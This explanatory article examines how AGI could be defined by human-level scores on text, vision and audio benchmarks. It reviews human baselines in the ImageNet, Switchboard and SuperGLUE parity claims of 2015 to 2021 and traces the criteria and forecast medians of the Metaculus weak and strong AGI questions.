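# Defining AGI by human-level scores on text, vision and audio benchmarks

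## What the definition says and what it leaves to be chosen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a system that does one job, such as playing chess. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Researchers have never agreed on what success would look like. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. A later proposal, the "coffee test," required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that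 machines would keep struggling with physical objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks.

Under one definition, AGI exists when a single AI system matches or beats humans on commonly used benchmarks for text, vision and audio. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example a thousand photographs and one point for each that the system labels correctly. Text, vision and audio are modalities, or kinds of input and output; a photograph and a video clip both belong to vision. The wording of the definition has no known single source. Forecasters use a family of similar definitions, including some on the forecasting site Metaculus. All of them aim to be operational, meaning that they state a procedure and a result that anyone can use to decide whether AGI exists.

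### Why forecasters want a definition they can check

A forecast that gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 can be judged only if people in 2040 agree on whether AGI has come. In 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong posted their dates for human-level AGI in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* without such agreement, because the organizers did not define the term.

Tim Dettmers, who worked on very large language models, took AGI to mean a system that makes no "silly" mistakes, and concluded that it would arrive with quantum computers in the mid-2030s or not at all. If the definition allowed stupid mistakes and required only that the system solve problems better than humans on average, he said he would roughly agree with another participant, Ethan Perez, whose median was around 2046. The same beliefs about computers thus gave him very different forecasts under the two definitions. Rohin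 Shah wrote that he did not know what people meant by AGI and forecast "transformative AI" instead. Another user decided to count a world where separate AI services did most economically useful tasks as one where AGI never came.

The organizers of an AI timelines forecasting thread pooled 14 forecasts and got a median of June 20, 2047. In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, one of them presented the figure mostly as a curiosity, because people had answered slightly different questions. The organizer saw a benefit in the vagueness, since it showed how many readings of AGI were in use. That is a reasonable case for leaving the term open in a discussion, but a weak one when the goal is a forecast. Two participants, who put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 39 percent and 5 percent, even considered a bet at odds of 78 to 22. To settle it, they would have needed to agree on what counted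 as AGI.

Larger surveys show a similar spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. (Language models drafted most of the report's text and researchers checked it, but these two figures come from the published survey.) A better-worded definition would not remove all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when the definition stays fixed. They also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's record, and a checkable definition would at least supply some.

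### Five blanks to fill

Two careful readers could apply the text, vision and audio definition to the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) gives the general reason in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, and these choices largely determine the verdict.

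In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) expresses much the same idea in symbols, writing the claim that an agent A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here T is the set of admissible tasks, μ is the probability of each task coming up, Π is the measure of performance, and B is the budget of computing, memory, samples, time and tools. Majumdar argues that without these four terms the claim is undefined rather than false. Both works are single-author preprints, but anyone can test their point by trying to apply the definition.

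The definition leaves five choices open: what counts as a single system, which benchmarks are "common," which humans set the standard, how to combine the scores, and under what conditions the system and the humans take the tests.

The requirement of a single system rules out a collection of specialists, such as a speech recognizer from one company and an image classifier from another. It is less clear whether it rules out a product that sends photographs to one network and recordings to another behind one chat window. If such a product counts, an engineer can meet the definition by wiring specialists together. Requiring one trained network would prevent this, but the result would then depend on internal design that outsiders often cannot inspect. A judge also has to decide whether the same version of the system must take every test, since a developer could otherwise tune one version for vision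 and another for audio.

The word "common" raises a different problem. Benchmarks become common by being public and staying in use, which gives them time to become saturated and contaminated. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If four systems score 97, 98, 98 and 99 out of 100, the ranking means little. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or near copies, are in a system's training data. This can happen when a website posts a bar exam question with its model answer and the developer's software collects the page. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. Benchmarks that were common when someone made a forecast may also be obsolete when a judge has to settle it, and their replacements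 are usually harder.

A definition based on text, vision and audio benchmarks leaves out action in the world. Perez's forecast in the LessWrong thread used a Metaculus definition that included it, which he summarized as a single model able to "see, talk, act, and reason." He split the route through existing techniques into stages, giving a 3/4 chance to human-level language, 2/3 to adding vision and 1/2 to adding action, and multiplied them to get 1/4. Without the action stage, his estimate would be 1/2, before any allowance for audio, which he did not treat as a separate stage.

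### Which humans

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, such as the average score of 200 adults who labeled the same photographs. Proposals for the group differ widely. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the world population as the ideal reference, but notes that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and so may set an easier bar than a sample of educated, healthy people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated adult. One LessWrong forecaster set the bar at an AI better at any task than any human living in 2020. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoid a single bar by grading systems in levels.

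Majumdar concludes from this variety that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything, which seems too strong for a forecaster's purposes. Anyone can still check a comparison with 200 adults if someone records who they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for a similar record of the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Sample size also affects whether a system "matches" humans. If only twenty people took the test, a one-point gap between system and humans may be noise, and the rules should specify in advance whether it counts as a tie.

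### How the scores combine: an invented example

A battery is a set of benchmarks judged together. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, for example, describes a battery that covers ten abilities. The aggregation rule turns the scores into one verdict, in that case by averaging them with equal weights. The example below uses invented numbers for one system and a group of humans who take a battery with one score per modality.

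| Modality | System | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98 | 85 | +13 |
| Vision | 84 | 85 | −1 |
| Audio | 78 | 82 | −4 |
| Average | 86.7 | 84 | +2.7 |

With the same scores, this system is an AGI if the rule compares averages, but not if the rule requires it to match humans in every modality. It scores one point below humans in vision and four below in audio.

The system's average is higher than the humans' because its surplus in text offsets its shortfalls elsewhere. If vision and audio are weighted equally, the system passes once text has a little over 16 percent of the total weight. Another rule would cap each score at the human level before averaging, so that a surplus in one modality could not offset a shortfall in another. The system's scores would then be 85, 84 and 78, which average 82.3 against the humans' 84, and it would fail. A capped average can reach the human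 average only if every modality reaches the human level, so this rule passes and fails the same systems as the pass-everything rule, but it also shows how far a system falls short.

An average can hide a low score on one test. A system with 100 in text, 100 in vision and 52 in audio would tie with these humans at 84, although few people would say it matched a person when its hearing was so poor. The pass-everything rule avoids this problem, but most people would fail it. About half of all people beat the median on any one test. If scores on different tests were unrelated, one person in eight would beat the median on all three of three tests, and about one in a thousand on all ten of ten. The true shares are higher because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but with many tests the rule still requires more of a machine than the typical human can do.

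Majumdar describes a measure between the two, the highest score that a system meets or exceeds on a chosen share of tasks, such as 90 percent. This measure allows for a few failures without letting a very high score on one task offset low scores on others, but someone still has to choose the percentage.

### Under what conditions

People and machines rarely take a test in the same way. A model needs a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. For example, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with ARC Prize's harness. Forrester separately describes OpenAI's own harness as the better one. If a definition of AGI doesn't name a harness,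 a judge can't tell which run should count.

The comparison also depends on how much time the human experts have. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* includes time in its definition. The experts get a fixed time t for each task, and a system that outperforms most of them on the majority of cognitive tasks counts as a "t-AGI." A one-second AGI would have to recognize objects and answer trivia quickly. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short passages or videos and do simple jobs on a computer. A system could qualify at one second but not at one minute, and a comparison of scores that ignores time would not show this.

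The most direct way to compare humans and models fairly is to test them under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Where that is impractical, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks testers to report the important differences.

### Definitions by work and by imitation

AGI can also be made testable without benchmarks. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not repeat the definition. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the charter's definition to mean that one would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job, and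 judges that this is clearly not yet true.

An economic definition avoids a serious objection to tests. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with a similar score could do. Looking at the work a machine actually does removes the need to infer its ability from a score. However, this evidence is slow to arrive and hard to interpret, because employers' decisions to adopt a technology depend on cost, law and habit as well as on what it can do. "Most" and "economically valuable" also need to be defined, much as "common" and "human" do.

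The older approach is to test imitation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. The test is whether a machine in one player's place can fool the interrogator. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He specified some conditions that the benchmark definition leaves open, such as who judges and for how long.

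Turing also deliberately restricted the game to text. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, which he counted as an advantage because it separates intellectual from physical capacities. A machine could therefore win without processing an image or a sound. It would win by resembling a person, however, and Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. That leaves open what to conclude about a machine that plays badly. A benchmark, by contrast, gives credit for a correct answer even if no human would have phrased it that way.

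## Human parity in vision, speech and text by separate systems, 2015 to 2021

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers reported that machines had matched or passed people on a well-known benchmark for images, then for speech, then for text. Microsoft built all three systems. The human scores came from few people and a different procedure each time, so they deserve as much attention as the machine scores.

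### Vision: ImageNet in 2015

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled photographs. From 2010, it supplied the images for a yearly contest. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then used them to label 100,000 test images whose correct labels the organizers kept private. The organizers ranked the systems by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct category was not among a system's five guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

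Early the next year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error of 4.94 percent, against 5.1 percent for humans. They believed this was the first published result to surpass people on the test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which came later and won the 2015 contest with 3.57 percent. He and colleagues reached 4.94 percent by combining the outputs of six neural networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71 percent on a separate set of 50,000 images, slightly worse than the human figure. With one guess per image instead of five, it was wrong 21.6 percent of the time.

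The human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample photographs per category. They found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who often did not know that the right category was on the list, so they used trained annotators. One annotator practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the same images.

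Another annotator, who practiced on only 100 images and labeled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 percent, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8 percent on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated the two annotators' combined error rate by counting an image as correct if either had labeled it correctly. This gave 2.4 percent on the 204 images that both had seen. The date when machines surpassed humans depends on which of these error rates is used as the human baseline.

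| Human standard | Human error (percent) | A system with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0 | Contest winner of 2013 (11.7) |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1 | He and colleagues, 2015 (4.94) |
| Either annotator correct | 2.4 | Contest winner of 2017 (2.25) |

The 2.4 percent figure understates human error because it depends on someone always knowing which annotator to believe, and both it and the 12.0 percent figure come from few images. The 5.1 percent figure comes from 1,500 images, but chance alone could still move it by about one percentage point in either direction, and the machine's lead was 0.16 points. The 2015 result would be more fairly described as a tie with one well-practiced person.

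The human annotator and GoogLeNet tended to fail on different images. About 37 percent of the annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as dogs, of which the test has more than 120 kinds. Another 24 percent came from not realizing that a category was on the list. The human score therefore partly measured knowledge of dog breeds and of the contest's categories. GoogLeNet had less trouble with animals, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. Their own system made no errors in 113 categories but missed 49 percent of the letter openers.

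Russakovsky and colleagues also found that about five of their 1,500 images, or 0.3 percent, had incorrect official labels. These errors affected the human's and the machine's scores about equally, but 0.3 percent is nearly twice the margin of the 2015 victory. Wrong labels are more common in harder tests that researchers build from the images systems get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 percent of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a later test that draws on ImageNet and other sources, have a wrong label. The estimate is rough because a single volunteer judged the images from the other sources, and it does not apply to the 2015 test.

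### Speech: Switchboard in 2016 and 2017

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in the system's transcript divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the reference is "I think it was on a Tuesday" and the system produces "I think it is on Tuesday," one of the seven words is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/7, or about 29 percent.

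Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Callers hesitate, correct themselves and slur words, which makes the recordings hard to transcribe. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) cites error rates of 43 percent in 1995 and 19.3 percent in 2000, and reports 8.0 percent for IBM's own system. It puts human error at around 4 percent. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft traced that widely cited figure to a "personal communication" and decided to measure human error themselves.

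Microsoft's team used a test set from 2000 with about two hours of Switchboard calls and an hour and a half of CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft already paid a vendor to transcribe recordings every week, and the team added the test recordings to one week's batch without comment. One transcriber wrote out each recording and another corrected it. The vendor's error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8 and 11.0 percent, a lead of about 20 words out of 21,400 on Switchboard, and the team announced human parity.

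IBM doubted the human figure. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers with good records take the same test. The transcribers learned the conventions behind the reference transcripts, listened to each recording several times and had a senior colleague check their work. The best transcriber did better than Microsoft's vendor, especially on CallHome.

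| Word error rate (percent) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

On Switchboard, whether Microsoft's system reached human parity depends on which transcriber it is compared with. IBM's three transcribers had error rates of 5.3, 5.7 and 6.1 percent before a senior colleague checked their work, so the system would have beaten one of them. The transcribers were clearly more accurate than the system on CallHome, where even the weakest of the three had an error rate of 8.7 percent before the check. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome a "distant dream."

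IBM also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the standard training recordings. This contamination could have let systems learn those voices. One component of IBM's system had an error rate of 7.2 percent on the Switchboard test, but 9.6 to 10.7 percent on four other test sets that researchers had not used for more than a decade. The recordings in those sets may be harder to transcribe, and IBM did not measure human error on them.

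Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 7.5 percent on the four test speakers who were not in the training recordings, against 5.9 percent on the others. But the vendor's transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed almost the same difference, 7.7 against 6.0 percent. This suggests the four speakers were probably harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure.

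Stolcke and Droppo granted that IBM had put much more thorough effort into its human baseline, but described human error as a "moving target." IBM's transcribers made 12 to 18 listening passes, and IBM then chose the transcriber with the lowest error on the test itself. They could also hear whole conversations, whereas Microsoft's vendor, like Microsoft's system, received short clips of one side. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would lower human error further. Stolcke and Droppo asked how much human effort the baseline should include. Microsoft had used ordinary professional work, which is the right standard for a company that wants to know whether software can replace its vendor, while IBM's standard is better for measuring how well people can do the task.

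In August 2017, Microsoft reached IBM's human figure as well. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported 5.1 percent on Switchboard with a system that used the earlier part of each conversation as context. They concluded that human performance is a range that depends on effort. But they tested the new system only on Switchboard, so the large gap on CallHome remained.

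Even a much better system could not have had an error rate far below 5 percent, because part of the measured error is disagreement between people. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objectively correct transcript and that people wrote the reference transcripts. On a similar set of calls, very careful transcribers disagreed with one another at a rate of 4.1 to 4.5 percent.

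Microsoft's 2016 system and the vendor's transcribers made mostly the same kinds of errors, with one exception. In the Switchboard calls, the system wrote an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation such as "uh" 29 times, while the transcribers did so 4 times. People say "uh" to show that they want to go on speaking and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to go on. To see whether people could tell the transcripts apart, Stolcke and Droppo set up an informal version of Turing's game at a conference. Visitors saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance and guessed which was which. They guessed correctly in 188 of 353 tries, or 53 percent, which is not significantly better than chance.

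### Text: SuperGLUE from 2019 to 2021

GLUE, a battery of nine English-language tasks, was released in 2018. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on it, against 87.1 for humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had by then released *SuperGLUE*, a harder battery of eight tasks. In one task, the system must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. In another, it reads about an event and chooses the more plausible cause or effect from two sentences. The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores, because Wang and colleagues had no fair way to weight them.

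The SuperGLUE benchmark was designed to include tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but systems of the time could not. For each promising candidate, its developers compared people with BERT, a leading language model at the time, and dropped tasks where the gap was small or BERT was ahead. On one rejected paraphrase-recognition task, BERT scored 91.9 percent and people scored 84 percent. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark from saturating at once, but it also means that part of the humans' initial lead of nearly 20 points over the best BERT system came from the choice of tasks.

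The human baseline was 89.8. Wang and colleagues took human scores for four of the tasks from earlier studies. For the other four, they hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. The workers practiced on up to 30 examples with the answers available, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. Three of these tasks used a sample of 100 questions.

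A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five workers each answered yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be correct about 99 percent of the time. The actual gain is smaller because workers make some of the same mistakes. Still, the perfect human scores on two of the tasks come from the majority vote of a small, preselected panel.

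Microsoft's language model DeBERTa closed the average gap in about 20 months, although Wang and colleagues had expected the gaps to be hard to close. *DeBERTa* (2020, later updated) gives scores of 89.9 for a single model on December 29, 2020, and 90.3 for a combination of models on January 6, 2021. The table compares the single model with the human baseline. For tasks with two measures, it uses their average.

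| Task | Humans | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| How committed a speaker is to a claim | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| Causes and effects | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| Questions with several right answers | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Missing names in news stories | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
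| Same word, same meaning | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 89.9 | +0.1 |

Humans were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa had the higher average because it led by nine points on questions with several right answers. Without that task, humans would have led by 1.2 points. The human score on that task is one of the less reliable ones, since it came from an earlier study and covered only part of the test set. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) correctly said that AI had passed the human average across the suite but not human performance on every task.

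Whether DeBERTa matched humans on SuperGLUE also depends on which tests are included. SuperGLUE comes with two diagnostic sets that do not count toward the score, one on linguistic and everyday knowledge and one on gender bias in interpreting pronouns. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) included these sets and rescaled all scores so that humans equal 1. DeBERTa's geometric mean was then 0.987, just below the human level. A geometric mean penalizes low scores more than an ordinary average does, but the ordinary average was also below 1, at 0.989. On the eight official tasks alone, the rescaled scores average about 1.01.

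*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) disputes the claim that benchmarks such as GLUE and SuperGLUE measure general language understanding. Both are collections of particular tasks in English. DeBERTa's score is good evidence that it could do those tasks, but weaker evidence that it could do anything else a reader of English can do.

### Different people and separate systems

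No one person took all three tests. The ImageNet baseline came from one practiced individual, Microsoft's speech baseline from a vendor's routine transcription, and much of the SuperGLUE baseline from a panel's vote. These methods also bias the baselines in different directions. A panel of five would probably have scored higher on ImageNet than the one annotator did, while a typical worker alone would probably have scored below the SuperGLUE panel. A definition of AGI that used these baselines would compare a machine with a composite person who has memorized 1,000 image categories, transcribes like a professional and reads as accurately as a panel. Giving all three tests to the same group of people would make the comparison fairer.

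Each system handled only one kind of input. The ImageNet system sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, the speech recognizers turned sound into words, and DeBERTa processed text. Microsoft and IBM both used ResNets, a design from image recognition, in their speech systems, but they had to train them on speech, and the resulting systems could not label photographs.

A definition of AGI that allowed a different system for each test could arguably have been met by January 2021, with ImageNet for vision, Switchboard for audio and SuperGLUE for text. Few people would have accepted three specialized systems as a general intelligence, which is a good reason to require a single system. Even a score on one benchmark could come from several models, since SuperGLUE's rules allowed a separate model for each of its eight tasks, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT for each one.

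## The Metaculus questions on when AGI will arrive

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus define AGI as a single system that passes every test on a short list. A set of specialized systems, like those for vision, speech and language from 2015 to 2021, would not qualify. Users estimate the probability of each possible arrival date, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. The median of that forecast is the date by which the crowd thinks there is a 50% chance the system will have arrived. About 1,800 people have forecast when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and about 1,900 have forecast when a "general" one will.

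### The weak question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when one system would pass four tests, all meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. An early version of the Metaculus question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Anthony wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks than the one in a separate Metaculus question, which was about an adversarial contest between humans and machines, and thought the four-test question set a somewhat lower bar.

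One test requires the system to reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest founded in 1990. The silver medal was for a program that could pass as a person in a text-only conversation, and no program ever won it.

Another test uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve from their knowledge of the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big," then "it" means the suitcase. The system must get at least 90 percent right, while guessing would give about 50 percent. The test set must be robust, meaning that word patterns don't give the answers away. The question names Winogrande as an example and allows any comparable set on which people score 90 percent or more.

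The mathematics test is the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 took a score of 600 out of 800. This is harder than the question implies, since only about a quarter of test-takers reach it. The system receives only images of the exam pages. To guard against contamination, its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed.

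The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984 in which an explorer collects keys and avoids traps in an underground maze. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little sign of whether it is doing well. The time limit matters because a computer can play far more than any person could. By 2018, specialized programs had explored all the rooms, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play.

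These tests cover text and images but not audio. A system that cannot process audio could therefore be weakly general, though it would fail a definition based on text, vision and audio.

### What "unified" excludes

A "single unified software system" must pass all four tests. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. Metaculus says this requirement is meant mainly to exclude a system assembled from separate programs, each specialized for one of the tests, rather than to test introspection.

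A chat model that hands the game to a separate game-playing program would fail under this clause, even if both ran behind one chat window. The clause is clearer than the phrase "single system" alone, but a spoken explanation is an imperfect check, because the chat model could watch the screen and describe what the other program was doing. If a language model writes and trains its own game-playing program during the test, it is also unclear whether the result is a patchwork or a sign of unusual generality.

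The question resolves if someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, or if developers confidently and credibly state that their existing system can. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the judges decide much later.

### Has only the Atari game been left?

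On February 14, 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had passed three of the four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited three OpenAI language models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT. That left only the Atari game. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

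Johnson, who writes for the University of California San Diego, reports that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. This success is surprising, since *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one in which people try to make the system fail. The result still doesn't quite meet the question's requirement that the system pass "reliably," because experienced judges know tricks that ordinary ones may not. For instance, they could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and many commercial chatbots would answer with a recognizable lecture about safety.

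The Winograd claim is weaker. In OpenAI's 2020 results, GPT-3 scored just short of 90 percent on the original schemas and well short of that on Winogrande. DeBERTa is a better candidate because it scored 95.9 percent on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, which consists of Winograd schemas. However, DeBERTa could not hold a conversation or process images.

GPT-4 scored at around the 90th percentile on the SAT. Mollick's summary gives the threshold as 75 percent, not the 75th percentile, but GPT-4 would clear either one. The conditions about images and training data are harder to meet. OpenAI has not published a list of GPT-4's training texts, so outsiders cannot count the SAT exams among them. Practice exams are common online, and a developer has no commercial reason to remove them from training data.

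Even if all three claims were correct, they would not resolve the question, because they concern three different models. GPT-3 could not read an image of an exam page, so it could never have passed all the tests. This objection is less serious than it was for the specialists of 2015 to 2021, because GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are successive general-purpose models, and a newer one can usually do what an older one could. One recent model could quite likely pass the three tests that Mollick listed, leaving aside the limit on SAT exams. But this would still have to be demonstrated, and the model would also have to pass the game test.

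### The strong question

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, wrote the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It opened on August 23, seven months after the weak question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies an older wording of the question onto a site where people bet with play money. Like the weak question, this version has four tests and a "unified" clause, but each test only has to be one that some humans can pass, rather than one that a typical graduate can pass.

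| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which judges ask difficult questions to unmask it |
| Robotics | Control suitable hardware and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| Knowledge | Average 90 percent on a broad multiple-choice test, with at least 75 percent in every subject |
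| Programming | Solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer |

The conversation test adds audio and uses adversarial judges. One well-designed demonstration is enough to pass either this test or the car task. No published Turing test of GPT-4.5 shows whether it would pass the conversation test, since the San Diego result came from a different kind of trial. A language model cannot attempt the car task without a robot body, so this question is broader than a definition based on text, vision and audio.

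The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. One LessWrong user discussing the benchmark cited typical scores of about 90 percent for experts and 35 percent for average people. The expert figure comes from people answering in their own fields, and nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects. An average of 90 percent is therefore probably beyond any individual human, although the Metaculus question was meant to include only tasks that some humans can do.

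GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU in March 2023, and later models have passed 90. The minimum for each subject is harder to check, because developers often publish only the average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded a version on March 15, 2026 that drops the minimum and keeps only the 90 percent average, so high scores can now offset a very poor one. People who forecast under the old wording were therefore answering a slightly harder question. Manifold's copy still has the old wording, although it is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as the original.

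On APPS, a program counts as correct if it passes every test case supplied with the problem, but Barnett later pointed out that a program could pass them all and still be wrong. Developers now mostly use newer coding tests, so APPS scores for recent models are hard to find. APPS came out only in 2021, so it must have been added to the question after forecasting had begun.

### How the medians moved

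Metaculus forecasters once expected weak AGI much sooner. Their median date was October 18, 2025 when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but that day passed without the Metaculus question resolving. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick remarked on March 10, 2026 that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

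The table gives later medians for both questions. The two earliest rows have no exact date, but the number of forecasters shows that each came before the other figures for the same question.

| When | Weak question | Strong question | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | | November 2031 | Metaculus |
| Before July 2025 | November 12, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| By February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
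| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 19, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2025 | November 10, 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus' list of AGI questions |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, a period of about 11 months, the median forecast on the weak AGI question moved 16 months later. The expected wait therefore grew from about 20 months to about 25. This seems odd, because AI models improved a great deal during that time.

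### Why the weak median moved later

The median forecast moved later partly because time passed. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance to dates before January 9, 2026, and a 50 percent chance to dates before April 19, 2027. Roughly a third of their August 2025 probability was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. If they had learned nothing else and spread this third over the remaining dates in proportion, the median would have moved to about the first half of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters had, if anything, come to expect AGI slightly sooner than the passage of time alone would suggest. This calculation is rough because it ignores the chance that judges will later decide that an existing system had already qualified, and because many users rarely update their forecasts.

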